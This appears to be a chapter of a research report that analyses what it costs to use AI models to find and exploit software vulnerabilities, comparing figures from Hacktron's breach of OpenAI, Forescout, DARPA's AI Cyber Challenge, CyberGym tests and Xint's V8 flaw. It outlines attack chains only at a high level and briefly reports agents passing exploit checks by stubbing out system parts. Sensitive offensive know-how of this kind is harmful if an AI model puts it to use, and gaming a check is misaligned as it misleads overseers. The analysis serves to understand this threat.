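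In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees and, through one of them, reached the company's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026) puts the time from first discovery to access at less than 72 hours. The reported cost covers a larger project. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* quotes the team as saying that its research into the same weakness at Slack, Zoom, Meta and other companies took three people two months and cost less than $3,000 in tokens in total.

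The phrase "in total" suggests that the figure includes the cost of failed sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 had struggled over several sessions to produce a working exploit before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which produced one in a few hours. If the only targets were Slack, Zoom, Meta, Shopify (which the team also mentions) and the forum where the attack on OpenAI began, the average cost would be under $600 per target, and any further targets would lower it.

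Most of that money did not go toward finding new flaws. The team used one flaw in libheif, an image-processing library, and had the model adapt the exploit to each company in a day or two. The flaw was not clearly a zero-day, because the library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, although the packaged version that OpenAI's forum software used did not include the change. The second weakness in the chain was a mistake in how OpenAI had set up its login system.

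Like Heelan, who had narrowed a kernel down to one file, Hacktron's team did much of the searching before the model started. They studied OpenAI's services and concluded that its user forum might offer a way in. They knew from earlier work that the forum software was a hard target, so they targeted one of the components it relies on. They then noticed that the forum software handled one type of image file differently from the others, which led them to libheif. Jaiswal and colleagues explain that they asked Opus 4.8 to inspect the library only at that point.

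Hacktron has published a more detailed cost breakdown for an exploit built on known flaws. In *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit*, Mohan Pedhapati, one of the same researchers, had Claude Opus 4.6 attack the outdated copy of the Chrome browser inside the chat program Discord. The work took a week and many sessions, with a good deal of what he calls "hand-holding". It used 2.33 billion tokens over 1,765 requests and cost $2,283, according to Hacktron's figures as reproduced in Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*.

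The Chrome exploit cost about 90 times as much as Kues's discovery and exploit together, even though it started from public flaws. Part of the difference must come from the target, since browsers are hard to exploit, and part from a newer model. Pedhapati also paid by the token, while Kues paid by the month, and nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from billing without a token count for the WordPress session.

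Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, predicts that what a group of attackers can do will soon be limited by how many tokens it can process rather than how many hackers it employs. He bases this on experiments in which agents built more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved four. If he is right, model fees will become a good measure of the cost of an attack. Tokens were not yet the limit in Hacktron's work in the summer of 2026. The work cost less than $3,000 over two months, or under $17 a day for each of the three researchers, so they could presumably have bought far more tokens. Kues also finished with half his weekly allowance unused.

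| Report | Figure | What it covers | What the researcher contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan, Linux | About $116 | All 100 runs of one batch | The component, the type of flaw and the relevant code |
| Searchlight Cyber, WordPress | $25 | One successful session, with the exploit | The program, and a claim that a flaw existed |
| Hacktron, image library | Under $3,000 | Two months of work on several companies | The library and the route to it |
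| Hacktron, Chrome | $2,283 | A week of sessions on one exploit | Known flaws and constant guidance |

The security researcher Max Justicz gives another such figure, roughly $5,000 for several exploits. That would be about $1,700 each for three exploits, or $500 each for ten. The cost per exploit also depends on whether the $5,000 includes failed attempts, so the figure is best read as the size of one person's budget.

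### Forescout and the $2.58 finding

A campaign over many programs avoids some of these problems because its total cost includes the failed searches. Forescout, a firm that secures connected devices, built a scaffold around publicly available models and searched ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the analysis took 10 hours, cost about $935, or $2.58 per finding, and led to 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them zero-days.

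The $2.58 is the average cost of about 362 findings ($935 divided by $2.58), not of those 99 vulnerabilities. Forescout appears to have counted everything the model reported before people checked it.

| Divide $935 by | Count | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Raw findings (implied) | 362 | $2.58 |
| Vulnerabilities | 99 | $9.44 |
| Zero-days | 66 | $14.17 |

About 27% of Forescout's raw findings were vulnerabilities, and 18% were zero-days. The roughly 263 findings that weren't vulnerabilities could be false reports, duplicates or harmless bugs. Forescout's cost per zero-day is five and a half times its cost per finding, but still very low.

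The firm checked the findings by hand, which took around 80 hours, or about 13 minutes per raw finding. Checking is a large part of the process because the cheap stage was static analysis, which examines code without running it. Static analysis produces no crash to confirm a bug, so someone has to decide whether each claim is true. The firm that looked for the 99 findings also validated them. A stricter count would include only those that the makers of the ten stacks have accepted.

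Even the $14.17 is far below the $417 to $833 per finding that Carlini and colleagues' OpenBSD campaign implies. Much of the difference is probably due to the targets, since network stacks like these often run in old devices that are hard to update. Anthropic's scaffold also did more checking, which raises the cost of a finding. Forescout's result shows that a cheap sweep of neglected code can find dozens of real flaws, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the same sweep would find in OpenBSD.

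Forescout also looked at binaries, the compiled programs that manufacturers ship without releasing the source code. A model has to work out what a binary does from its machine instructions, which Forescout found cost around six times as much as reading source code and took twice as long. If binaries yielded flaws at the same rate as source code, Forescout's prices would rise to about $57 per vulnerability and $85 per zero-day. The yield could easily be lower, since a model that misunderstands the code will miss flaws in it. Heelan's and Kues's searches used source code, as did the largest of the developers' searches, so their prices do not apply to the closed software in many industrial and household devices.

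### Does $20 per WordPress plugin flaw add up?

Researchers from two security firms, TrendAI and CHT Security, spent three days building a system to search WordPress plugins for vulnerabilities. The system reads each plugin's code, sets up a test site and tries each suspected flaw in a browser. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* reports that 72 hours of scanning turned up more than 300 critical zero-days. The system's dashboard recorded about 222 million tokens over 95 tasks, from which Steven Yu of TrendAI calculated an average cost of about $20 per vulnerability.

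This $20 figure is better than Forescout's $2.58 in one respect, because it counts flaws that people had checked. Automatic tests removed more than 80% of the false reports, and the researchers then verified every remaining finding by hand, taking 30 to 60 minutes on each. But the cost is a problem because it implies a very high rate per token. Three hundred flaws at $20 each come to $6,000, which is about $27 per million for 222 million tokens. Pedhapati's Chrome bill works out at 98 cents per million, and the hypothetical run used earlier to explain billing comes to 97 cents.

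The article does not name the model, but Claude Opus 4.6 can serve as a test case.

| If the 222 million tokens cost | Total | Per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| $0.98 per million, as on the Chrome bill | $218 | $0.73 |
| $5 per million (all new input) | $1,110 | $3.70 |
| $25 per million (all output) | $5,550 | $18.50 |
| $27 per million, as the $20 average implies | $6,000 | $20.00 |

Even if every token had been an output token, which is impossible for a system that reads code, the average cost at Opus 4.6 prices would have been below $20. So either the model was much more expensive than Opus 4.6, or the three published numbers do not describe the same thing.

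Staff time or server costs could explain the gap, but that is less likely because Yu seems to have calculated the $20 from the token count. The 95 tasks may have been only part of the campaign. Or the $20 may be closer to the cost per task than the cost per flaw. At $20 each, the 95 tasks would have cost $1,900, or about $8.60 per million tokens, which is still high but possible for a system that made little use of caching. Each flaw would then have cost about $6.

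The most promising explanation is that the dashboard left out cached tokens, since some tools count only new input and output. In the invented run, 95% of the input was cached. Billing for those tokens but not counting them raises the apparent rate from 97 cents to about $16 per million tokens. If 98% of the input were cached, the apparent rate would be $27. That share is realistic, since Peng and colleagues measured an even higher one. If the dashboard did leave out cached tokens, the campaign would have used about 7 billion tokens, and the $20 figure would be right.

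The article doesn't include enough information to tell which explanation is correct. The fees per flaw could have been anywhere from under $1 to about $20, and the published average is at the top of that range. If the token count was complete and the model had an ordinary price, Yu overstated the cost. Estimating the campaign's cost at another model's prices requires knowing which tokens the dashboard counted, because that changes the result by a factor of 27.

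Yu is more concerned that readers will apply the figure to other software. "It depends heavily on the security of the codebase," he told Help Net Security, adding that the same spending might not produce the same results elsewhere. There are more than a million WordPress plugins, and volunteers working alone maintain many of them. A run on a poorly secured plugin costs about as much as a run on a well-secured program of the same size but succeeds far more often, which lowers the expected cost of finding a vulnerability.

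The system also favored flaws it could test by itself. It stopped when an exploit needed a working payment account or a code sent by text message, and some cases needed a person to decide whether a feature was intended or malicious. Such flaws are probably underrepresented among the 300 and would cost more to find. The article does not give the number of plugins scanned, which would show how often a randomly chosen plugin has a critical flaw.

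Kues's $25 and TrendAI's $20 both concern WordPress, but they measure different things, and it is a coincidence that they are close. Kues paid $25 for a single successful session against the core program, which he describes as one of the most hardened targets there is. TrendAI's $20 is an average over hundreds of finds in code of very uneven quality.

### FFmpeg again, and a count without a price

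The security firm depthfirst reported finding 21 flaws in FFmpeg for about $1,000, or $48 each. Anthropic's search of the same library cost $10,000, or about $3,300 per fixed flaw. Taken at face value, these figures make depthfirst's search about 70 times cheaper per flaw.

Most of that ratio comes from the difference in flaw counts, because Anthropic's price is based on only the three flaws that maintainers had fixed when it published. If Anthropic had also found 21, its price would have been $476 per flaw and the ratio would have dropped to ten. The remaining factor of ten is the difference between the two bills, which may not cover the same work. Anthropic's bill includes failed runs, so the two are comparable only if depthfirst's $1,000 does too. Anthropic's scaffold also discarded minor bugs, and a search that keeps them will report more flaws for the same money.

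The order of the searches can also affect their cost. Once maintainers fix the flaws from one search, the next has to find different ones, which could make it more expensive. But a later searcher may have a cheaper or better model and can learn from what the earlier one published. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to run both systems on the same version of FFmpeg and have the same people judge the results.

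Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, has reported 14,090 findings, far more than any of these campaigns, but without a bill and a definition of "findings", the count can't be used to estimate what the company spent. That many findings would cost about $36,000 at Forescout's $2.58 per finding and about $282,000 at TrendAI's $20. The totals differ by a factor of eight because one price is for raw findings and the other is for verified flaws, and Palo Alto Networks' count could refer to either.

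### The searches nobody publishes

Researchers write about searches that worked. A report of a search that found nothing would attract few readers and no clients, so the published prices come from successful searches. This biases the figures from hobbyists who report only a winning run, and also those from careful researchers, even the ones who count every failed run on the way to a find.

In the earlier example, a $2 run succeeds once in 50 tries, so the expected cost of a find is $100. If many people try, and each stops after a find or after spending $50, about 40% of them find something. They publish their total cost, including failed runs, and these totals average about $24. The other 60% spend $50 each and publish nothing. Every published figure is accurate, but the average is only about a quarter of the expected cost because the searches that would have cost more than $50 were abandoned.

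Heelan's $116 covers a full batch of runs, but it may still understate the average cost of finding a vulnerability. If other researchers ran o3 a hundred times on other parts of the kernel and found nothing, the average should include what they spent, and nobody knows how much that was.

Published failures tend to appear in accounts of a later or related success. Readers know about Hacktron's unsuccessful sessions with Opus 4.8 because Opus 5 then succeeded. PentesterLab (2026) describes another case, which might not have been published if every tool had failed. Eddie Zhang tested several tools on a flaw in the network-management program phpIPAM. The flaw was not yet public, so the models could not have read about it. An autonomous agent called Strix missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. At the rate on Pedhapati's Chrome bill, that failure would have cost about $59, more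 than twice as much as Kues's success. Leading commercial models found the flaw only on some attempts. A small model running on local hardware found it every time, with a simple program that took it through the code file by file.

The choice of target is also a form of selection. TrendAI chose an ecosystem known for weak code, and Forescout chose a kind of software in which flaws tend to last for years. These are sensible targets for someone who wants to get flaws fixed, but their average cost will be lower than the average for software in general. Attackers publish no figures. Yu believes that they already run searches like his at scale, and if so, the published figures omit a large share of the world's spending on this work, successful or not.

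The smart-contract study by Xiao and colleagues is much less exposed to this bias within its own search, because the researchers fixed their list of contracts by stated rules and published the cost of scanning all of them. A firm could also reduce the bias by announcing its targets and budget before it starts. Forescout's report comes close, since the $935 covers all ten stacks it searched, but a firm that had searched ten stacks and found only two minor bugs would probably not have issued a report.

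Publication bias could easily make the $25 figure too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, and a find like Kues's would still have cost less in model fees than the $20,000 Anthropic spent on its OpenBSD campaign. At $25 per session, the expected cost would be $500 if one session in 20 succeeded and $2,500 if one in 100 did. It would reach $20,000 only if there were about 800 sessions for each success. That many unreported failures is conceivable across all security research, but hard to believe of one firm in the weeks after a model's release.

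## Controlled tests of what drives the cost

In a controlled test, researchers choose the tasks in advance, run every system on all of them and count every run, including failures. Each target contains a flaw that someone has already found or planted, so the researchers know what the system should find. They can measure how often a system succeeds instead of guessing from a single find, and they can compare systems on the same tasks.

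The drawback is that nobody has to choose a target or search where there may be nothing to find. Suppose a run costs c and finds a flaw with probability p if the target contains one, but only a share q of targets do. If runs on empty targets cost the same, the expected cost of a find is

E = c/(pq)

Most benchmarks use only targets known to contain a flaw, which sets q to 1. In the smart-contract study by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5 found flaws in two of 2,849 contracts, at $1.22 per run, or $1,738 per find. A benchmark of only those two contracts would have put the cost at $1.22 per find. Controlled tests explain differences in cost between searches much better than they predict the cost of a search for zero-days.

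### One model in three scaffolds

CyberGym is a benchmark of real, known vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ programs. In each task, an agent must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program. Lu and colleagues ran four agents on ten of these tasks. They tested each agent on its own and with each of four add-ons meant to save money, for a total of 200 runs.

Lu and colleagues told the agents where outside input enters the program and gave brief guidance on its format, but did not describe the flaw. Each run could last up to two hours. Any crash counted as a success, even if it came from a flaw other than the known one. The costs below are for the agents without add-ons and include failed runs. Lu and colleagues checked them against the providers' usage records.

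| Agent | Model | Cost of ten tasks | Solved | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $8.58 | 10 | $0.86 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | $21.43 | 8 | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $21.06 | 5 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $49.34 | 5 | $9.87 |

OpenCode and Cybench used the same model on the same tasks, but each success cost 11.5 times as much with Cybench. Cybench's runs cost nearly six times as much on average, and half of them failed. The gap widens if the crash must also disappear in the repaired version of the program, which suggests that the agent found the known flaw. By that count, OpenCode solved eight tasks at $1.07 each and Cybench solved three at $16.45 each.

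Each agent attempted each task only once per setting, so some of the difference could be luck. Over all five settings, including those with add-ons, OpenCode succeeded in 50 runs out of 50, Cybench in 21 and EnIGMA in 19. Dividing each agent's total spending by its successes gives $1.04 for OpenCode, $7.68 for Cybench and $7.83 for EnIGMA. A sevenfold difference is therefore a safer estimate than 11.5, especially since $49.34 was Cybench's highest cost in any of the five settings. Each agent's 50 runs used the same ten tasks, so the ratio could differ on other programs.

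Lu and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from how the scaffolds handle a long history. Cybench and EnIGMA cut it short, which can remove something the agent has already worked out and make it reread the code. This can also make caching less useful, because less of the history matches the stored text. In 38 of the 67 failed runs, the records show no sign that the agent ran a candidate input and saw the result, and none of those 38 were OpenCode runs.

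### What the agents spend tokens on

Lu and colleagues sorted the agents' 32,924 model calls by purpose. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of the tokens, and reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it took 17.3%, for a total of 60.4%. The total is more reliable than the split. During a review, the researchers moved about 3,000 calls from the first category to the second, which more than tripled the second category's share but changed the total by only 0.2 percentage points.

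The 60.4% figure includes the history that the scaffold resends with each call, so it doesn't measure fresh thinking alone. But the same two activities accounted for 68.7% of the obstacles the researchers identified in failed runs, while trouble with using tools or writing the test input accounted for only about 9%. A cheaper search would therefore have to reduce how much code the agent reads or help it understand the code sooner.

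One of the four add-ons compresses the history, another suggests likely flaws in advance, a third reports which code a test input reached, and the last provides a map of the program. Lu and colleagues compared each of 160 runs that used an add-on with a run by the same agent on the same task without one. Both runs succeeded and the add-on reduced the cost in only 39 pairs (24.4%). In 21 pairs only the run without the add-on succeeded, and in 14 only the run with it did.

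Some add-ons use a model themselves, so they can cost more than they save. The one that suggests likely flaws cut Codex's main-model cost by about 39%, but the add-on's own model fees left the total 15% higher. All four add-ons made OpenCode more expensive, by 18% to 31%. The worst result was EnIGMA with the program map, which solved two tasks for $58.22, or $29.11 each. That is 34 times OpenCode's cost per success with the same main model.

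Total costs can also be misleading. Compressing the history cut Codex's total cost across all ten tasks by 26%, but raised the cost by 10% on the seven tasks that Codex solved both with and without compression. The saving came from the other three tasks, at least one of which failed each time. Anyone searching for vulnerabilities has to pay for failed runs too, so that saving counts, but with so few runs, it may only mean that a failed run happened to stop earlier.

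Lu and colleagues then built an add-on that records how input reaches a suspicious piece of code, so the agent doesn't have to work it out again. On 20 other CyberGym tasks, it cut the cost by 18.0% for Codex and 23.7% for OpenCode without losing any successes. This result is less independent because they were testing their own tool, and they again used one run per setting. A few expensive runs could explain savings of that size, but could hardly explain the sevenfold difference between scaffolds.

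### Why a Node.js exploit can cost five cents

The lowest costs in a controlled test come from searching packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. Developers share millions of these reusable packages. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) presents an agent that looks for four types of flaw in which outside input reaches a sensitive operation without proper checks. The agent lists suspicious places in the code, discards those an attacker couldn't reach, works out the input needed, and writes an exploit. A separate program runs the exploit and checks whether it had the intended effect.

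The agent produced valid exploits for 433 (84%) of 517 packages from public benchmarks, all known to be vulnerable. The average cost over every sample in the study was $0.089 per package. Ni and colleagues also report a cost of $0.084 per valid exploit, but this covers only the packages that the agent exploited, so it leaves out the money spent on failures. Their other figure, $0.050, includes all the spending but divides it by every valid exploit, and the agent often wrote several for one package.

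A third price, the cost per vulnerable package, is more useful to someone who wants to know how many packages are vulnerable. The study covered 1,036 packages, so the total cost was about $92. The agent produced a valid exploit for 713 of them, or about 13 cents each.

Several things make this cheap. Nine out of ten benchmark packages contain fewer than about 32,500 tokens of code. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $5 per million tokens, reading such a package once would cost at most about 16 cents, and Ni and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a smaller model chosen partly for its price. The agent also knew which four types of flaw to look for, and these tend to involve a short list of recognizable operations, so a text search can find the places worth reading. A program could then check each exploit at almost no cost. Three quarters of the packages came from collections in which every package was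 vulnerable, so q was close to 1.

The remaining quarter is more like a search for zero-days. Ni and colleagues took 260 packages released or updated in December 2025. A text search had flagged them for risky operations, but nobody knew whether they were vulnerable. The agent produced exploits that passed the automatic check for 84 packages, and manual review accepted 36 of those. The study gives no separate cost for this sample. At its average costs for each type of flaw, the 260 packages would have cost about $23.50, or 65 cents for each of the 36. That is 13 times the five-cent figure and probably still too low, because new packages tend to be larger. When the study came out, three maintainers had acknowledged the reports. That makes the cost nearly $8 per acknowledged flaw, though it will fall if more do.

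The reviewers rejected 57% of the automatic successes on the new packages but only 12% on the benchmarks, probably because the agent keeps trying until something passes the check. If a package has a flaw, exploiting it is usually the easiest way to pass, but without one the agent can still pass by doing something no real attacker could do, such as replacing part of the system with a stand-in or calling internal code that outsiders can't reach. Ni and colleagues reviewed strictly and think some of the rejected cases may be real. Even so, a check that works well on a benchmark can be much less reliable in a real search, and the cost per automatic success will then understate the cost of finding a real vulnerability.

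### DARPA's $152

The largest controlled test so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, systems from seven teams had about 143 hours to find and repair flaws in open-source C and Java software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes finalists and organizers, puts each team's budget at $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for model fees. The organizers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of them by hand, drawing on old vulnerabilities, so that the models could not have seen them in training.

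DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, though Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 "per competition task".

A task here is a much smaller unit than a flaw. Carney, who managed the competition, defines it in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* as any one of four successes: an input that proves a flaw, a patch, a correct judgment of someone else's bug report, or a bundle that links these together. A team that proved a flaw, patched it and linked the two had three successes. The press sometimes missed this distinction. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* gave the price as "$152 Per Fix". Carney puts total spending at $359,000, including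 $82,000 in model fees. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 per fix.

The $152 figure is also hard to reconcile with the total bill. A proof earned one to two points and a patch three to six, depending on how quickly the team submitted it. The teams' scores and the 91 correct bundles that Zhang and colleagues counted imply a total of between about 400 and 710 scored successes.

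| Divide $359,000 by | Count | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Scored successes | About 400 to 710 | About $510 to $900 |
| All flaws found (DARPA's count) | 72 | $4,986 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 | $6,648 |
| Real flaws found (DARPA's count) | 18 | $19,944 |

Dividing only the model fees by the number of scored successes gives about $115 to $205, a range that includes DARPA's figure of $152. DARPA may therefore have left out the cost of cloud computers, which made up 77% of the spending. Alternatively, it may have included all the spending but counted repeated successes. That would give $152 if the count were about 2,360. One system generated more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed, and repeats on that scale could bring the count that high.

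The costs per flaw in the table are too high for a single search, because seven teams searched the same software and often found the same flaws. The spending of the winner, Team Atlanta, is a better guide. It used 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model credits, about $103,000 in total. Its score means that it proved at least 40 different flaws, so it spent at most about $2,600 on each, including the cost of writing patches. The cost per real flaw is the least useful row, because the teams put most of their effort into finding planted flaws.

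The competition still has advantages over a company's report of its own search. The organizers chose the targets, knew where they had planted flaws, set the budgets and judged every submission by the same rules. They also published the losing teams' results. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through, and the last-place system used 8% of its computing budget and scored under 10 points against the winner's 393. A company whose search had gone like that would probably not have published a price. But DARPA had an interest in showing that the competition had succeeded, and it promoted the lowest of the available prices. It also released the totals, so others can calculate the other prices.

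Researchers can also use a known set of flaws to check what a language model adds. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no model, on the parts of the software that contained planted flaws, and it found 34 of the 63 in 8,906 hours of processor time. At an assumed five cents an hour, that would cost about $445, or $13 per flaw. The fuzzer had an unfair advantage because the researchers knew where to point it. Still, more than half of the planted flaws did not need a language model, and a team that used one to find them may have paid for expensive reasoning unnecessarily. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of that improvement to the models.

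### Six drivers of the cost

Together, these tests and some of the outside researchers' results show roughly how much most factors affect the cost of a search.

| Driver | Comparison | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Cybench and OpenCode, same model and tasks | 7 times per success |
| Model and token price | GPT-5.5 in Codex and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in OpenCode | 36 times per success, but the scaffold also differs |
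| Size and hardness of the target | Codex on two sets of CyberGym tasks | 3 times per success |
| Source or binary | Forescout's two kinds of search | About 6 times for the analysis |
| Hints | Heelan's searches of one command and of all commands | About 30 times per success |
| Automatic confirmation | No direct comparison | Unknown |

Multiplying the rows for scaffold, target, binary and hints gives a factor of nearly 4,000, enough to raise the cost of a find from $5 to $19,000. Nobody has measured these effects together, so the product is only a rough guide, but it shows that two honest, complete cost figures can differ greatly even under the same accounting.

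The effect of the model is hard to isolate because none of these tests changed only the model. In the second test by Lu and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 17 of 20 tasks for $132.65, or $7.80 each. OpenCode solved all 20 for $4.38, or 22 cents each, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model than the one it used in the first test. The two agents also ran different models in the first test, where OpenCode cost about a third as much per success, so neither test shows how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

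A low token price does not guarantee a low total cost. In the first test, tokens cost about 40 cents per million for EnIGMA with the program map and about $1.60 per million for Codex with the compressed history. But EnIGMA used 14.5 million tokens per task and Codex used about one million, so EnIGMA's tasks cost nearly four times as much.

Costs also vary a great deal between targets in the same benchmark. Codex cost an average of $2.14 per task on the first ten CyberGym tasks and $6.63 on the other 20, with the same model and time limit. An estimate based only on the first ten would have been too low for the others by a factor of about three. In the Node.js study, larger packages cost more and the agent failed on them more often. A large program can cost more to test even when the model reads only a small part of it. Wireshark, a network analysis tool used in DARPA's final, has 4.9 million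 lines of code and 20.9 gigabytes of test programs, and it exhausted the disk space or memory of some of the competing systems.

Binaries cost more to search because the agent must first recover readable code. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe a search of Windows drivers, most of which have no public source code. They found models ineffective on raw binaries, so they used a decompiler, a program that reconstructs approximate source code. They then had a model give the functions and variables meaningful names, because good names and correct data types led to better reports.

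Ni and colleagues renamed variables and removed comments in 143 packages to test whether their agent was relying on memory. The agent exploited 107 of them, compared with 108 before. The one it could no longer exploit was a library of more than 1,000 files, where it spent most of its allowed steps rereading file lists and searching for clues. Missing names made almost no difference in small packages, but they may matter much more in large programs, where searching binaries would already be most expensive.

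Hints reduce the amount of code an agent has to read. In two thirds of the scored challenges in DARPA's final, the systems received a recent change to the code and had to determine whether it had introduced a flaw. Of the 22 planted flaws that the systems found and the fuzzer missed, 15 were in these challenges. The changes that contained flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, in programs of up to 4.9 million lines. Someone searching for zero-days can narrow the search similarly by examining only new code, but will miss old flaws like the 27-year-old one that Carlini and colleagues found in OpenBSD.

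In one comparison, a better scaffold helped more than knowing the flaw in advance. Ni and colleagues compared their agent with PoCGen, a tool that starts from a published report of the flaw, on 299 packages. PoCGen cost $0.097 per package and produced 253 valid exploits. Their own agent, which had no such report, cost $0.085 per package and produced 268. They attribute PoCGen's higher cost partly to the several near-identical requests it sends the model after a failure. Here again, the researchers were comparing their own tool with someone else's.

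Automatic confirmation affects both the cost of finding a vulnerability and whether that cost figure is meaningful. With a crash detector, an agent can test thousands of guesses about memory errors without human review. The fuzzer that searched DARPA's challenges relied on the same kind of automatic check and found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to several causes, including the more complicated input that Java programs require and flaws that slow a program down or exhaust its memory.

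Flaws that don't cause a crash are harder to confirm. Bajaj and colleagues had agents search about 25 web applications. The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities after testing each one on a local copy of the application. Automatic triage then removed half, and people who checked the rest still found many false reports. In one, an agent reported that a user could see another user's data, but the application was meant to let both of them see it. For device firmware, even running a test can require new equipment. During one search, the agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records wireless traffic, and recommended specific models.

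## How the cost changes over time and with further search

The set of flaws in a benchmark doesn't change, but in real software, maintainers keep fixing the flaws that earlier searches found, which leaves the harder ones. Meanwhile, AI developers keep releasing models that find a given flaw more cheaply. An accurate cost estimate can therefore become, within months, too high for finding the same flaw again or too low for finding a new one.

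### One V8 flaw, from $350 to $4.24

The security firm Xint reported the steepest fall among these prices. In November 2026 it published the results of testing seven generally available models on one critical zero-day in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the flaw was not in the models' training data.

| When | Result | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
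| May, or "eight months ago" | Not found | $350 | 25 hours |
| July | Found | $43 | Not given |
| September | Found | $4.24 | 13 minutes |

The first and last costs differ by a factor of 83, but the $350 was spent without a find. With the earlier model, a find might have cost less than $350, cost thousands of dollars, or been impossible at any price. If the 25 hours were 25 one-hour runs at $14 each, a model that succeeds in 14% of its runs would still have about a 1-in-40 chance of failing all 25, even though its expected cost per find would be $100. If the 25 hours were one long run, a single failure is very weak evidence of how a second run would have gone.

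The two successes are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Xint's summary of the test doesn't state the number of runs per model, the share that succeeded, or whether the prices include failed runs. If the September model found the flaw in one run out of ten, and $4.24 is the price of the run that worked, the expected cost per find was $42.40, almost exactly the July figure. In that case, if the July model found the flaw every time, the cost per find hardly changed. If instead only the July price leaves out failures, the real fall was more than tenfold.

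The information Xint gave the models also matters. Heelan reports that 30 million tokens cost about $30 in experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, and at that rate $4.24 buys about 4 million. If 95% of those were repeats, as in the invented run used earlier to explain billing, the model read only about 200,000 tokens of new material, a small part of a browser engine. Either the model chose well or someone pointed it toward the right code. Knowing where to look made about a 30-fold difference in Heelan's search of the Linux kernel, and a factor of that size would raise $4.24 to $127.

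Xint had to know about the flaw before it could run the test, so the price leaves out the cost of searching code that contains no flaws. The choice of flaw can also exaggerate the trend. If every model had missed the flaw, there would have been no prices to compare, and if the earlier model had found it for $5, the series would have shown little change in price. Testing ten flaws chosen by a fixed rule would show whether this one is typical.

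Xint sells vulnerability discovery, so reports of cheap attacks help its sales. But Xint also argued in April, in posts listed on its blog, that the scaffolding around a model matters more than having the best model. A test in which an off-the-shelf model finds a critical flaw for $4 does not obviously support that argument.

How quickly the cost fell is also uncertain, because Xint gives two dates for the failed attempt. One is eight months earlier, which means January if counted from the September result or March if counted from November. The other is May, when Xint describes the flaw as still out of reach. These months may refer to when each model came out or to when Xint ran it. The failure could therefore have come anywhere from four to eight months before the $4.24 result.

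The series shows that a model anyone could use in September found a critical flaw it had not read about, at least once, for a few dollars in fees. An earlier model failed at least once with about 80 times the money. This is reasonable evidence that prices are falling, but poor evidence of how fast. The tenfold fall between July and September, if repeated every two months, would amount to a factor of a million in a year.

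### Cheaper tokens, fewer tokens and better odds

The expected cost of a find depends on the price of a token, the number of tokens in a run and the share of runs that succeed:

cost per find = price per token × tokens per run ÷ success rate

*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a security firm that studies attacks by AI models, attributes falling attack costs to the last two terms, as newer models need fewer steps per attempt and succeed more often. Both changes can lower costs even if providers don't cut their prices.

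Improving the success rate can reduce the cost most when the rate is very low. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that a rate of 1% looks like low ability, but an attacker who needs only one success may be able to afford hundreds of attempts. At $2 a run, an improvement from 0.1% to 1% cuts the expected cost from $2,000 to $200, though it would barely show on a benchmark chart. An improvement from 50% to 100% saves only $2. This could explain why the cost of finding a single flaw sometimes collapses within months, as models go from almost never finding it to usually finding it. After that, any further saving has to come from the other two terms.

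The figures suggest that Xint's cost fell mainly because the newer model took less time, not because tokens became cheaper. The September model cost nearly $20 an hour, compared with $14 an hour for the failed attempt, but it needed only 13 minutes. Hourly cost is a crude substitute for a token count, since a faster model can use more tokens in an hour and some setups run several agents at once.

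*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of language-model prices in general, estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and by almost 32 for higher-performance models. Yet the cost of running the benchmarks stayed constant or rose, because better scores came from larger models and longer reasoning. If the same holds for vulnerability research, finding the kinds of flaws that models found last year would get cheaper, while a search with the newest model would cost as much as before. If prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a flaw that cost $43 to find in July would have cost $29 to $33 to find in September, or $24 at the fastest rate.

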